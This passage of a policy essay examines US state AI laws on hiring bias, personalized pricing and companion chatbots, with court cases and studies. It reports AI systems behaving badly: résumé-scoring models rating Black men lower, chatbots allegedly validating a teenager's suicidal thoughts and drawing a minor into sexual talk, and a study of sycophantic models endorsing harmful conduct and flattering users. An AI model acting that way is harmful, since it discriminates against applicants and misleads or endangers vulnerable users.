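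Even a large, reliable gap does not show intent or a violation of the law. The software might require a license that 70% of the men and 49% of the women hold, and pass five in seven license holders of either sex. That alone would produce the rates of 50% and 35%. The legal question would then be whether the job requires the license. In a federal employment case, the employer must show that its criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served it as well with less effect on women.

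The ratio can also hide a serious problem. If the software passes 98% of men and 85% of women, the ratio is 0.87, which is too high to be flagged, even though the software rejects women more than seven times as often as men.

### An audit of résumé scoring, and the Workday case

Audits can separate the effect of race or sex from the effect of qualifications. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 fictional résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly varied the names and qualifications, so they could attribute differences between groups with similar qualifications to the names. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences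 would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points at a given score cutoff.

The four-fifths rule would not flag such an effect. If 50% of white men and 47% of equally qualified Black men got through, the ratio would be 0.94, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. Yet 30 more of every 1,000 Black men would lose a chance because of their names, and treating applicants differently by race is illegal however small the difference. The audit is limited evidence about real hiring, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and the models date from 2024 or earlier. An employer might remove names, but schools and addresses can reveal much of the same information. The result for women is also a reason not to assume which group a model will disfavor.

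The main court test concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after failing in more than 100 applications to employers that used its software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

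The two rulings establish that, at least in that court, an ordinary civil-rights statute can apply to a software company that makes no hiring decisions of its own, but neither decided whether the software discriminates. It took Mobley more than two years to get permission to notify other applicants, and he still had to prove his case.

### The progressive argument

Progressives who want laws like Colorado's point to harm that has already happened. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state reviewed more than 22,000 of the cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused had lost tax refunds or wages to penalties they didn't owe. They were out of work, had little money for a lawyer, and couldn't switch to a different unemployment agency.

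Private markets often have the same fault. Landlords who are unhappy with a tenant-screening company can switch to another, but a tenant whom the company scores wrongly is not its customer and cannot. The landlord may not mind a few mistaken rejections when other applicants are waiting. Competition therefore does little to correct errors that harm the people being judged, especially if other landlords use the same score.

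These people also can't see how the software judged them. Mobley knew he had received a rejection in the middle of the night, but not what it was based on. A rejected applicant can't compute a selection ratio, because that requires the results for every applicant, which only the employer or the vendor has. As a result, many victims never learn that they have a claim.

One argument for state regulation is that states have acted before Congress in the past. New York banned employment discrimination in 1945, nineteen years before Congress did. In 2002, California became the first state to pass a law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and Congress still hasn't passed a general one. State laws also often protect more people. The main federal employment discrimination statute covers only employers with at least 15 workers, while Colorado's also covers smaller ones.

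Finally, progressives argue that concern about catastrophe should not displace the regulation of bias. Someone can believe that AI might help terrorists make a weapon and still object to a bargain in which Congress regulates that risk but stops states from regulating bias. Everyone would gain protection from catastrophe, but people who are already being refused jobs and apartments would lose state protection from bias. Those who put catastrophe first can answer that a pandemic or a failed power grid would hurt poor people worst. This is a good reason to regulate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show why a legislature can't regulate bias as well.

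The argument is a weaker reason to regulate software alone. Managers and loan officers also discriminate, and researchers can't test one manager on 361,000 résumés. If testing makes software fairer than the people it replaces, a law that makes software expensive to use could leave applicants worse off. But because software is easy to test, it is reasonable to expect companies to do some testing.

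### Whether existing civil-rights law is enough

Libertarians reply that discrimination is already illegal whatever tool a company uses, and several cases resolved without an AI statute support them. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who used a housing voucher, was turned down for an apartment after a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and others sued under fair-housing law. In 2024 the company settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop using such scores for voucher holders for five years. The next year the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

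But both relied on disparate impact, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules barring organizations it funds from using practices with discriminatory effects.

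Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into federal employment law in 1991 and a president can't remove it by order. But the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can't enforce the rules on discriminatory effects by organizations that receive federal money. With the repeal, nobody can bring such a case over race under the federal rules against an organization funded by the Justice Department.

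The objection is therefore still right about what the law forbids, but it describes much less accurately how people are protected. Protection now depends on private plaintiffs, who lack the data, and on state officials. Colorado's new act will help plaintiffs a little because they will learn that software played a role. They won't learn whether the software selects women at 0.7 times the rate of men, because no company has to calculate that. The testing requirement was probably the most useful of the removed provisions for people suing under existing law.

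### Small deployers and politically shaped outputs

The complaint about small businesses has some merit. A property manager with 60 employees would have been too large for the 2024 act's exemption, so it would have needed a risk program and a yearly assessment of software it had bought and couldn't inspect. The act reduced this burden by letting one assessment cover several similar systems and by requiring developers to supply documentation. Still, if the manager had only 40 applicants a year, its own figures would have proved almost nothing, as the example of 20 men and 20 women shows.

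The developer is better placed to run the test because it can combine results from hundreds of customers. A law could require developers to test for unequal results and publish the findings, and require only notices and records from small deployers. Ball's draft statute would instead have blocked states from imposing such rules on the developer, but not on the property manager.

The other worry is that a duty to prevent unequal results will push companies to adjust what their models say about politics or history. The 2024 act gave little ground for this worry about chatbots' opinions. It applied to decisions in eight areas, and it excluded ordinary chatbots with a policy against harmful content unless someone used them as a substantial factor in such a decision. But *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the same worry drives a July 2026 federal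 proposal, which singled out Colorado's law after the state had already repealed it.

A company that finds a ratio of 0.7 in its hiring or lending may be tempted to add points to women's scores until the gap closes. Federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex since 1991, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had passed. A company can respond lawfully in other ways, such as by dropping a criterion that doesn't predict performance. The 2024 act didn't explain which responses were lawful, and its "reasonable care" standard gave cautious companies a reason to adopt unlawful ones.

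The Justice Department claims that requiring a company to avoid unjustified disparate impact violates equal protection. If that is right, much of the federal employment law that Congress passed in 1991 is also in doubt, whether or not AI is involved.

### A federal floor for civil rights

There is a good case for a federal rule, because hiring software is sold nationally and it would be odd for a right to equal treatment to differ between Colorado and Kansas. Polis made a version of this case when he signed the 2024 act. In the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, Thierer praises his call for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens." That approach would cap state protections, whereas federal civil-rights law has usually set a minimum, and the statutes on employment and housing expressly allow states to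 go further.

Congress could follow the same model by requiring developers to test decision software for unequal results and deployers to keep records of outcomes by group, and by letting people sue when either fails to. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a similar law, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which includes independent audits and a right to sue. A federal law would cover people in states that will never pass their own, and developers could run one set of tests for the whole country.

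In a federal law, people's right to sue would matter more than which agency enforces it. Since 2025, federal agencies have stopped enforcing a civil-rights theory even though the statute hasn't changed. A federal law that only those agencies could enforce would currently protect very few people, and if it also displaced state law, applicants in Colorado would be worse off. A federal minimum standard that people could enforce themselves would work better than fifty separate state laws. Until Congress passes one, a state law that gave developers a modest duty to test their systems would add more protection than Colorado's notices do.

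## New York's law on prices set from personal data

New York's pricing law relies on a notice, as Colorado's rewritten act does. Since November 2025, a company that uses a New York shopper's personal data to set a price has had to say so beside the price. A retail trade group sued on free-speech grounds and lost in the trial court. In 2026 several states and cities went further and banned the practice, some only for groceries. They had little evidence of how common it is, and in theory it can help or hurt shoppers.

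### Three practices that pricing bills mix together

Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, sets a price for one customer using data about that customer. Dynamic pricing changes a price with demand, supply or the time of day, so everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. A ride app that raises all fares when a concert ends is using dynamic pricing. If it also charges one rider more because her phone battery is low, that extra charge is personalized pricing. Price fixing differs from both because it requires competitors to coordinate, which they can do through shared software without speaking to one another.

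The best-known price-fixing case of this kind concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Future of Privacy Forum's *A Price to Pay* recounts that in 2024 the Justice Department and eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it used private rental data to help landlords collude. A landlord with ten empty apartments would normally cut the rent to draw tenants from the building next door. If both landlords give the program their current rents and vacancies and follow its advice, each can keep rents high with less fear that the other will undercut them. This requires no data about the tenants. In November 2025 RealPage agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to a settlement that bars its software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents.

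Price fixing has been illegal since the Sherman Act of 1890, but courts are still deciding how the act applies to software. In July 2026, in a case about Atlantic City casino hotels, a federal appeals court wrote that pricing algorithms make it "possible for firms to collude in ways that were inconceivable in 1890." Lee A. Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, cited the ruling in Senate testimony a week later (*Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, 2026).

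Counts of AI pricing bills often combine all three practices. R Street Institute's *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing* (2026) objects to more than 50 such bills in 24 states in 2025. In *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing*, an analysis for Consumer Reports, Tan (2025) counted 51 bills in 24 states by July of that year. Of these, 33 dealt with price fixing (mostly of rents), 13 with personalized pricing and 12 with dynamic pricing, with some bills covering more than one. Most of the bills were therefore about price fixing, which R Street also wants antitrust officials to police, though only federal ones.

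R Street has a better point about careless definitions. A Maine bill on food sellers defined dynamic pricing to include any price that changes with demand or the weather, so it needed exceptions for happy hours and seafood. A Minnesota bill would have banned the use of AI to adjust prices in real time, even if every customer paid the same price.

### The notice and the retailers' lawsuit

Governor Hochul signed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act on May 9, 2025, as part of the state budget. It covers businesses that set a price with an algorithm using personal data specific to a New York consumer. The business must display this sentence in capital letters beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The act exempts some subscription deals and doesn't limit what businesses may charge.

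The trade group CCIA objects in *Why New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Misses the Mark* (2025) that even a zip code or a past purchase can trigger the notice. It expects that delivery apps will have to display the notice merely because a longer trip costs more.

The National Retail Federation sued on July 2, 2025, and the attorney general held off enforcement while the trial judge considered the case. Under the First Amendment, the government usually can't make a company say something. Courts are more lenient when the statement is factual, uncontroversial and about the company's own products or terms. The retailers argued that the notice fails this test because it sounds like a warning. CCIA compares it to a required label on bagels saying they contain Albany tap water, which would be true but would make customers wonder what was wrong with the water.

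Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on October 8, 2025. He ruled that the retailers had not plausibly alleged a violation of their members' free-speech rights, Stempel reported for Reuters. The bagel comparison is weak in one respect, because the water is the same for every buyer, while a shopper's data may change what that shopper pays.

The retailers appealed, and the case was still pending in February 2026, when EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the notice. On the other side, WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) argues that New York never showed that prices set from personal data harm the public. A win might not help the retailers much, because states that lost the power to require a notice might ban such prices instead. A ban avoids the compelled-speech problem because it doesn't require a seller to say anything.

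### Two buyers and one product

Suppose a product costs a seller $2 to supply. One buyer would pay up to $10 for it and another up to $5. If the seller has to choose one price, it can sell to only the first buyer at $10 for a profit of $8, or to both at $5 for a total profit of $6. The seller therefore charges $10, and the second buyer goes without. With personalized prices of $10 and $5, the seller serves both buyers and makes a profit of $11.

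Now suppose the second buyer would pay up to $7. A single price of $7 earns the seller $5 from each buyer, for a total of $10, which is more than the $8 from selling only to the first. Both buyers get the product, and the first pays $3 less than it is worth to her. Personalized prices of $10 and $7 raise the seller's profit to $13, but no additional buyer gets the product, and the extra $3 comes entirely from the first buyer.

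| What the buyers would pay | Best single price | Profit | Profit with personalized prices | Effect of personalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $5 | $10, one sale | $8 | $11 | Second buyer gets the product |
| $10 and $7 | $7, two sales | $10 | $13 | First buyer pays $3 more |

The two cases differ only in what the second buyer would pay. The outcome changes at $6, where either single price earns the seller $8. CCIA argues that algorithmic pricing tends to benefit consumers as long as it increases the quantity sold, which it does in the first case but not the second. Hepner argues that under a single price, the customers most likely to walk away keep the price down for everybody else, as happens in the second case. A legislator can't tell which case is more common without evidence about real buyers.

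Even in the first case, the second buyer pays exactly what the product is worth to her, so the seller gets the whole benefit of the extra sale. She benefits only if the seller underestimates what she would pay or a competitor offers her a lower price. She also isn't necessarily the poorer buyer. CCIA says that lower-income shoppers gain most from personalized prices, but someone without a car may pay more at the nearest store because she can't easily reach another.

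Hepner cites a 2024 paper by the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that buyers can do badly when only some sellers have the data to personalize prices. They also found that buyers gain as a group if all the sellers personalize and most people would buy from one of them anyway, because the sellers then compete for each customer.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, which Hepner also cites, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra measured the effect through field experiments at ZipRecruiter, an online hiring service that had been charging small employers $99 a month. In the first experiment, the company offered thousands of new customers randomly chosen prices from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to predict what different kinds of employers would pay, then tested personalized prices on a new group. They estimated that the best single price would increase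 profit by 55% over the old one, and that personalizing would add another 19%. Compared with the best single price, personalization left buyers worse off as a group, but more than 60% of them did better.

But that best single price was well above $99. Much of the extra profit came from learning that the company could charge everyone more, which no law on personalized pricing would prevent. The buyers were businesses purchasing a hiring service, so the percentages may not apply to families buying groceries.

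### Evidence on what companies do

In January 2025 the FTC published preliminary findings from a study of companies that sell pricing tools. It had ordered eight firms, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and McKinsey, to provide information, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. FTC staff found that such firms helped grocers, clothing stores and other sellers tailor online prices to a shopper's location, browsing history and how long items stayed in the shopping cart. The firms had at least 250 clients.

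This is good evidence that the tools exist and that sellers buy them, but it doesn't establish how many shoppers paid more or how much more they paid. The staff also relied on hypothetical examples. In one, a website shows a new parent more expensive baby thermometers, which changes the products it promotes rather than the price of any one product. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman of the FTC that month, has called the report rushed and said the agency should have asked the sellers directly (Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*).

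In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, published a test of real prices on Instacart, the grocery delivery service. The groups had 437 volunteers in four cities put the same groceries from the same store into their carts at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets differed by about 7%, which the groups estimated could cost a family of four $1,200 a year.

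The test did not show that personal data caused the differences. Instacart replied that critics had confused price experiments with surveillance pricing, and Hepner concedes that there is "a significant kernel of truth" in this. If Instacart varied its prices at random, New York's law wouldn't require a notice. The $1,200 loss applies only to a family that always gets the high price instead of the low one, and a family that sometimes got each would lose much less. Instacart stopped the practice after a public backlash, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026).

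Target's app is a clearer example. Seven California district attorneys alleged that it raised some prices by as much as $100 once a customer's phone showed they were at the store, and so less likely to shop elsewhere. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle the case.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Uber and Delta, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and, in some cases, drivers' pay. Their answers may provide better evidence. Delta and JetBlue denied using personal data to set individual fares, and Walmart and Target had recently made similar statements. If any of these statements is false, the company may have broken existing law on deception.

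### Maryland and the bans of 2026

As introduced, Maryland's HB 895 would have banned food retailers from changing prices within a business day (dynamic pricing) and from using "surveillance data" to set a price for a particular customer or group. Its definition of dynamic pricing excluded discounts, promotions and loyalty benefits.

EPIC's *(Maryland) H.B. 895* supported the bill but pointed out a loophole in this exception. A store could raise the list price of a $5 box of cereal to $9 and then give each customer a personal "discount" to whatever that customer would pay, often far more than $5. EPIC also thought the bill would ban ordinary student and senior discounts. Hepner says the law Maryland eventually adopted "only purports to address surveillance pricing."

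By early spring 2026, legislators in at least 24 states had introduced more than 40 bills on personalized pricing that year, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Some copied New York's notice word for word. Others proposed bans, and a Rhode Island bill would have banned only price increases, leaving the same loophole as in EPIC's cereal example. The table shows where the main measures stood in mid-November. It draws mostly on Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). The New Jersey details come from MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) and PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

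| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Notice | In force; retailers appealed |
| New York State | Ban | Passed in June; governor had not signed |
| Maryland | Ban | Law |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries; one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels | Law since July |
| Connecticut | Ban | Law |
| Colorado | Ban covering prices and wages | Governor vetoed it |
| Seattle | Ban | Law since October |
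| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council passed it 44–5 on November 12 |
| FTC | Notice | Proposed in August |

Hepner told the Senate on August 4 that no ban had yet become law, evidently not counting the laws in Maryland and New Jersey. The disagreement over whether those laws are bans is partly about how many exceptions a ban can have.

### Whether existing law is enough

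R Street, like Ball, would leave prices to competition and to existing antitrust and consumer law. If one seller overcharges, a rival can offer a better deal, and AI shopping agents may soon make that deal easier to find.

Competition works less well when shoppers see only their own price, because they may not realize they have a reason to look elsewhere. Antitrust law doesn't address this problem when sellers haven't colluded, and the federal statute on price discrimination mainly protects businesses that buy goods to resell.

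Consumer law might apply, but courts have rarely had to decide. Hepner found two notable cases, the one against Target and a 2015 suit accusing Farmers Insurance of raising premiums for customers who were unlikely to leave. Both settled before a ruling. The Farmers plaintiffs were also helped by state insurance regulations that specifically condemned the practice, which suggests a specific rule made the general law easier to use.

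Hepner argues for a ban mainly on the moral grounds that people should pay roughly the same price for the same thing and that a seller shouldn't use private information to find out how desperate a customer is. The model law in the testimony would ban using personal data to set prices, with narrow exceptions. Sellers could still advertise discounts for groups such as students and veterans, charge for the real cost of delivery, and run loyalty programs that treat all members alike.

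One objection is that a buyer who would pay only $5 gets nothing under a single price of $10. A public student discount would reach her if she is a student, but if she likes the product less than other people do, the ban might exclude her. Hepner's argument is therefore stronger for necessities such as food, which most people will buy at almost any price, than for things people can easily do without.

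Some conservatives also want limits. Republican Senator Josh Hawley chaired the hearing at which Hepner testified. Ferguson's FTC proposed in August 2026 to treat personalized pricing as unfair or deceptive if customers don't expect it and the company doesn't clearly disclose it. The FTC's examples of likely violations include a hotel that charges more to a traveler attending a funeral, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The House Oversight Committee (2026), which Republicans lead, applauded the proposal. But this support is mostly for disclosure. Ferguson said the FTC has no authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances (MLex's *US FTC seeking input on enforcement policy on personalized pricing* (2026)).

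*Keeping an Eye on Surveillance Pricing and Wage Legislation* (Lipton, 2025) notes that states have traditionally gone beyond federal rules on prices and pay, for example by setting higher minimum wages. Progressives who want states to act can point to this history.

### Local stores, national websites and the use of a notice

A state can regulate grocery stores with little effect elsewhere, because the stores and most of their customers are in the state. An online retailer sells everywhere, but it can use the delivery address to turn off personalized prices for customers in New Jersey, which is far cheaper than training a separate AI model for one state. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Smalley that some companies may respond to New York City's ban by changing their prices nationwide, though they would not have to.

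In other markets, it is harder to decide which government should regulate. A San Francisco news outlet found that hotel websites charged less for the same New York rooms when the reporter's browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. The customer's state and the hotel's state could both claim authority over that sale. The 1978 airline deregulation act broadly bars state rules related to fares, so effective limits on fares would have to come from the federal government. Rent-setting software needs both state and federal regulation, because the harm to a tenant is local but landlords across the country use the same program.

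New York's notice doesn't help an individual shopper much. In the earlier example, the buyer who pays $10 and the buyer who pays $7 would see the same notice, and neither would learn who got the better deal. The notice can accompany a coupon as well as a markup. R Street warns of "disclosure fatigue," the habit of ignoring constant warnings such as European cookie pop-ups.

A more useful Illinois bill, HB 4248, would have required sellers to list the types of data they used, let customers opt out of surveillance pricing and provide a "non-personalized baseline price" on request. A seller could still set that baseline artificially high, as in the $9 cereal example. Massachusetts has a rule on advertised discounts that could prevent this. It protects a seller from a charge of faking a discount if at least 40% of its sales in the previous six months were at the comparison price.

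The notice has been more useful to lawyers. Hepner reports that a class action against *The Washington Post* over its subscription prices originated in New York's disclosure law, though the plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C. One state's notice can produce evidence for customers elsewhere, which is a good reason to have a national one. According to PPC Land, the FTC's proposal would make companies nationwide disclose the basis for a personalized price and the types of data behind it. But the proposal is only a statement of how the agency intends to enforce existing law, and a later commission could withdraw it. A notice requirement in a federal statute would last longer, and if Congress made it a minimum standard, states could still ban personalized prices in their own grocery stores.

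## State laws on companion chatbots and addictive design

New York passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and California followed that October, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* recounts. People use these chatbots for ongoing personal relationships, such as friendship, romance or informal therapy. By mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), at least eleven states had such laws, including Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Georgia. The first laws relied mainly on notices, as New York's pricing law does. Several newer laws also restrict how companies design chatbots for children.

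### From notices to design rules

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The operator, meaning the company that offers the chatbot, must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human
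- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

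From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, so a company that doesn't ask can avoid most of them.

Idaho's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026), the Conversational AI Safety Act, goes further on design by barring operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" to make them use a chatbot more. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from telling a minor that it is human or sentient, simulating emotional dependence, or playing out a romance between an adult and a child. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The penalty is $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000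 per operator, or actual damages if they are higher.

Idaho's act closely follows a Nebraska law, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and bans "manipulative engagement techniques," which IAPP's *A view from DC* says include asking a child to buy something to keep the relationship going. Oregon's law covers fewer products. It applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

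In 2026, California passed a second and much stricter statute, Adam's Law, named after a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, who killed himself in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. Newsom had vetoed a 2025 bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversation. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after other advocates objected to bypassing the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Legislators based Adam's Law partly on that proposal. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* reports that it passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

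The bill reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. It also requires notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default. Only a parent can change these settings. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Operators must also try to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively.

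| | California SB 243 | California Adam's Law | Washington HB 2225 | Idaho SB 1297 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Whom the rules for minors protect | Users the operator knows are minors | All users, unless the operator determines their age | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Users the operator knows or is reasonably certain are minors |
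| Reminder to minors that they are talking to AI | Every three hours | Periodic | Every hour | Permanent label, or every three hours |
| Design rules for minors | Break reminders | Time limits; memory and notifications off | No manipulative engagement techniques | No unpredictable rewards |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Injured users, under the state's consumer-protection act | Attorney general |

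Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties toward minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements begin on July 1, so California will apparently require no break reminders for six months. The new law is also harder to sue under, because a child can recover only actual damages, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Operators with revenue below $500 million don't need an independent audit until 2032, a delay that would probably have covered Character.AI, the company that faced the first prominent lawsuits.

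Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that many operators will have to comply with the California, Oregon and Washington laws at once. But most of the differences between the laws are in settings that a company can change without retraining a model. An operator that reminds every minor once an hour satisfies the reminder rules in all three states, and Gluck expects some operators to adopt hourly reminders for all users.

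### Character.AI and the courts

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to customized characters, over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the characters. Other families later sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado. They alleged that the company's chatbots had isolated her and drawn her into sexual conversations before she killed herself.

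In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's case proceed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. Conway said she wasn't prepared to decide at that stage that the words were speech. She also allowed product-liability claims over the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death.

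In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that features such as infinite scroll had hooked her as a child and harmed her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and both companies said they would appeal. The judge had allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their users post but not for their own design choices.

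A 2024 California law against addictive feeds bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed rule as a whole, partly because whether a feed is protected expression may depend on how each company's algorithm works. The court blocked a rule on hiding "like" counts from children.

These decisions support the libertarian claim that existing law can reach new products, but they also show how slowly it does so. Garcia's case took 15 months to settle, and Character.AI did not announce that it would bar minors from open-ended chats until October 2025, a year after she sued.

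A company may not have enough money to pay everyone it harms. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Four judgments of $10 million each would exceed that sum, so the limit on liability that Ball describes for catastrophes also applies to harms from companion chatbots.

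### What studies of dependence have measured

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, describes the largest early experiment. The researchers had 981 American adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants then rated their loneliness, their contact with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and their problematic use of it.

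The assigned conditions made only modest differences. People who used voice at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

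That pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no comparison group that avoided chatbots. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence for California's two-hour limit. The trial included no children, whom most of these laws are meant to protect.

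Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing addictive design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In randomized trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly a model tried to build a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but grew more attached to them and more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. A month of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. Because the researchers controlled the feature itself, these trials are better evidence that a design choice can create attachment.

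The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In the study, when people described deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct, AI models endorsed it 49% more often than human respondents did. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also trusted sycophantic models more and were more eager to use them again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their models sycophantic.

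Most evidence about teenagers comes from surveys. The committee reports that about half of them have used companion chatbots and 11% use one daily. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, a news article by Jocelyn Wiener (2026), describes another survey in which nearly a third of the teenagers said that talking to an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking to friends. A lonely teenager may get comfort from that, and the committee quotes research finding that chatbots often supplement human relationships. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

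"Addiction" is too strong a word for what these studies measured. Psychiatrists use it for a loss of control that continues despite serious harm. The American diagnostic manual recognizes gambling as a behavioral addiction, lists video gaming only as a condition for further study and has no entry for chatbots. The MIT trial measured self-reported dependence and problematic use, Kirk's study measured attachment and wanting, and Cheng's study measured trust and the desire to return. A growing desire for something that gives less pleasure resembles one part of addiction, but no controlled study has yet shown that chatbots make many people unable to stop.

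A legislature doesn't need that proof to prohibit chatbots from encouraging a child's suicide. It also doesn't need much proof to ban unpredictable, slot-machine-style rewards for children, who lose little without them. It should have better evidence before imposing a fixed daily limit, which affects a child practicing Spanish as much as one talking to a romantic chatbot.

### The conservative argument

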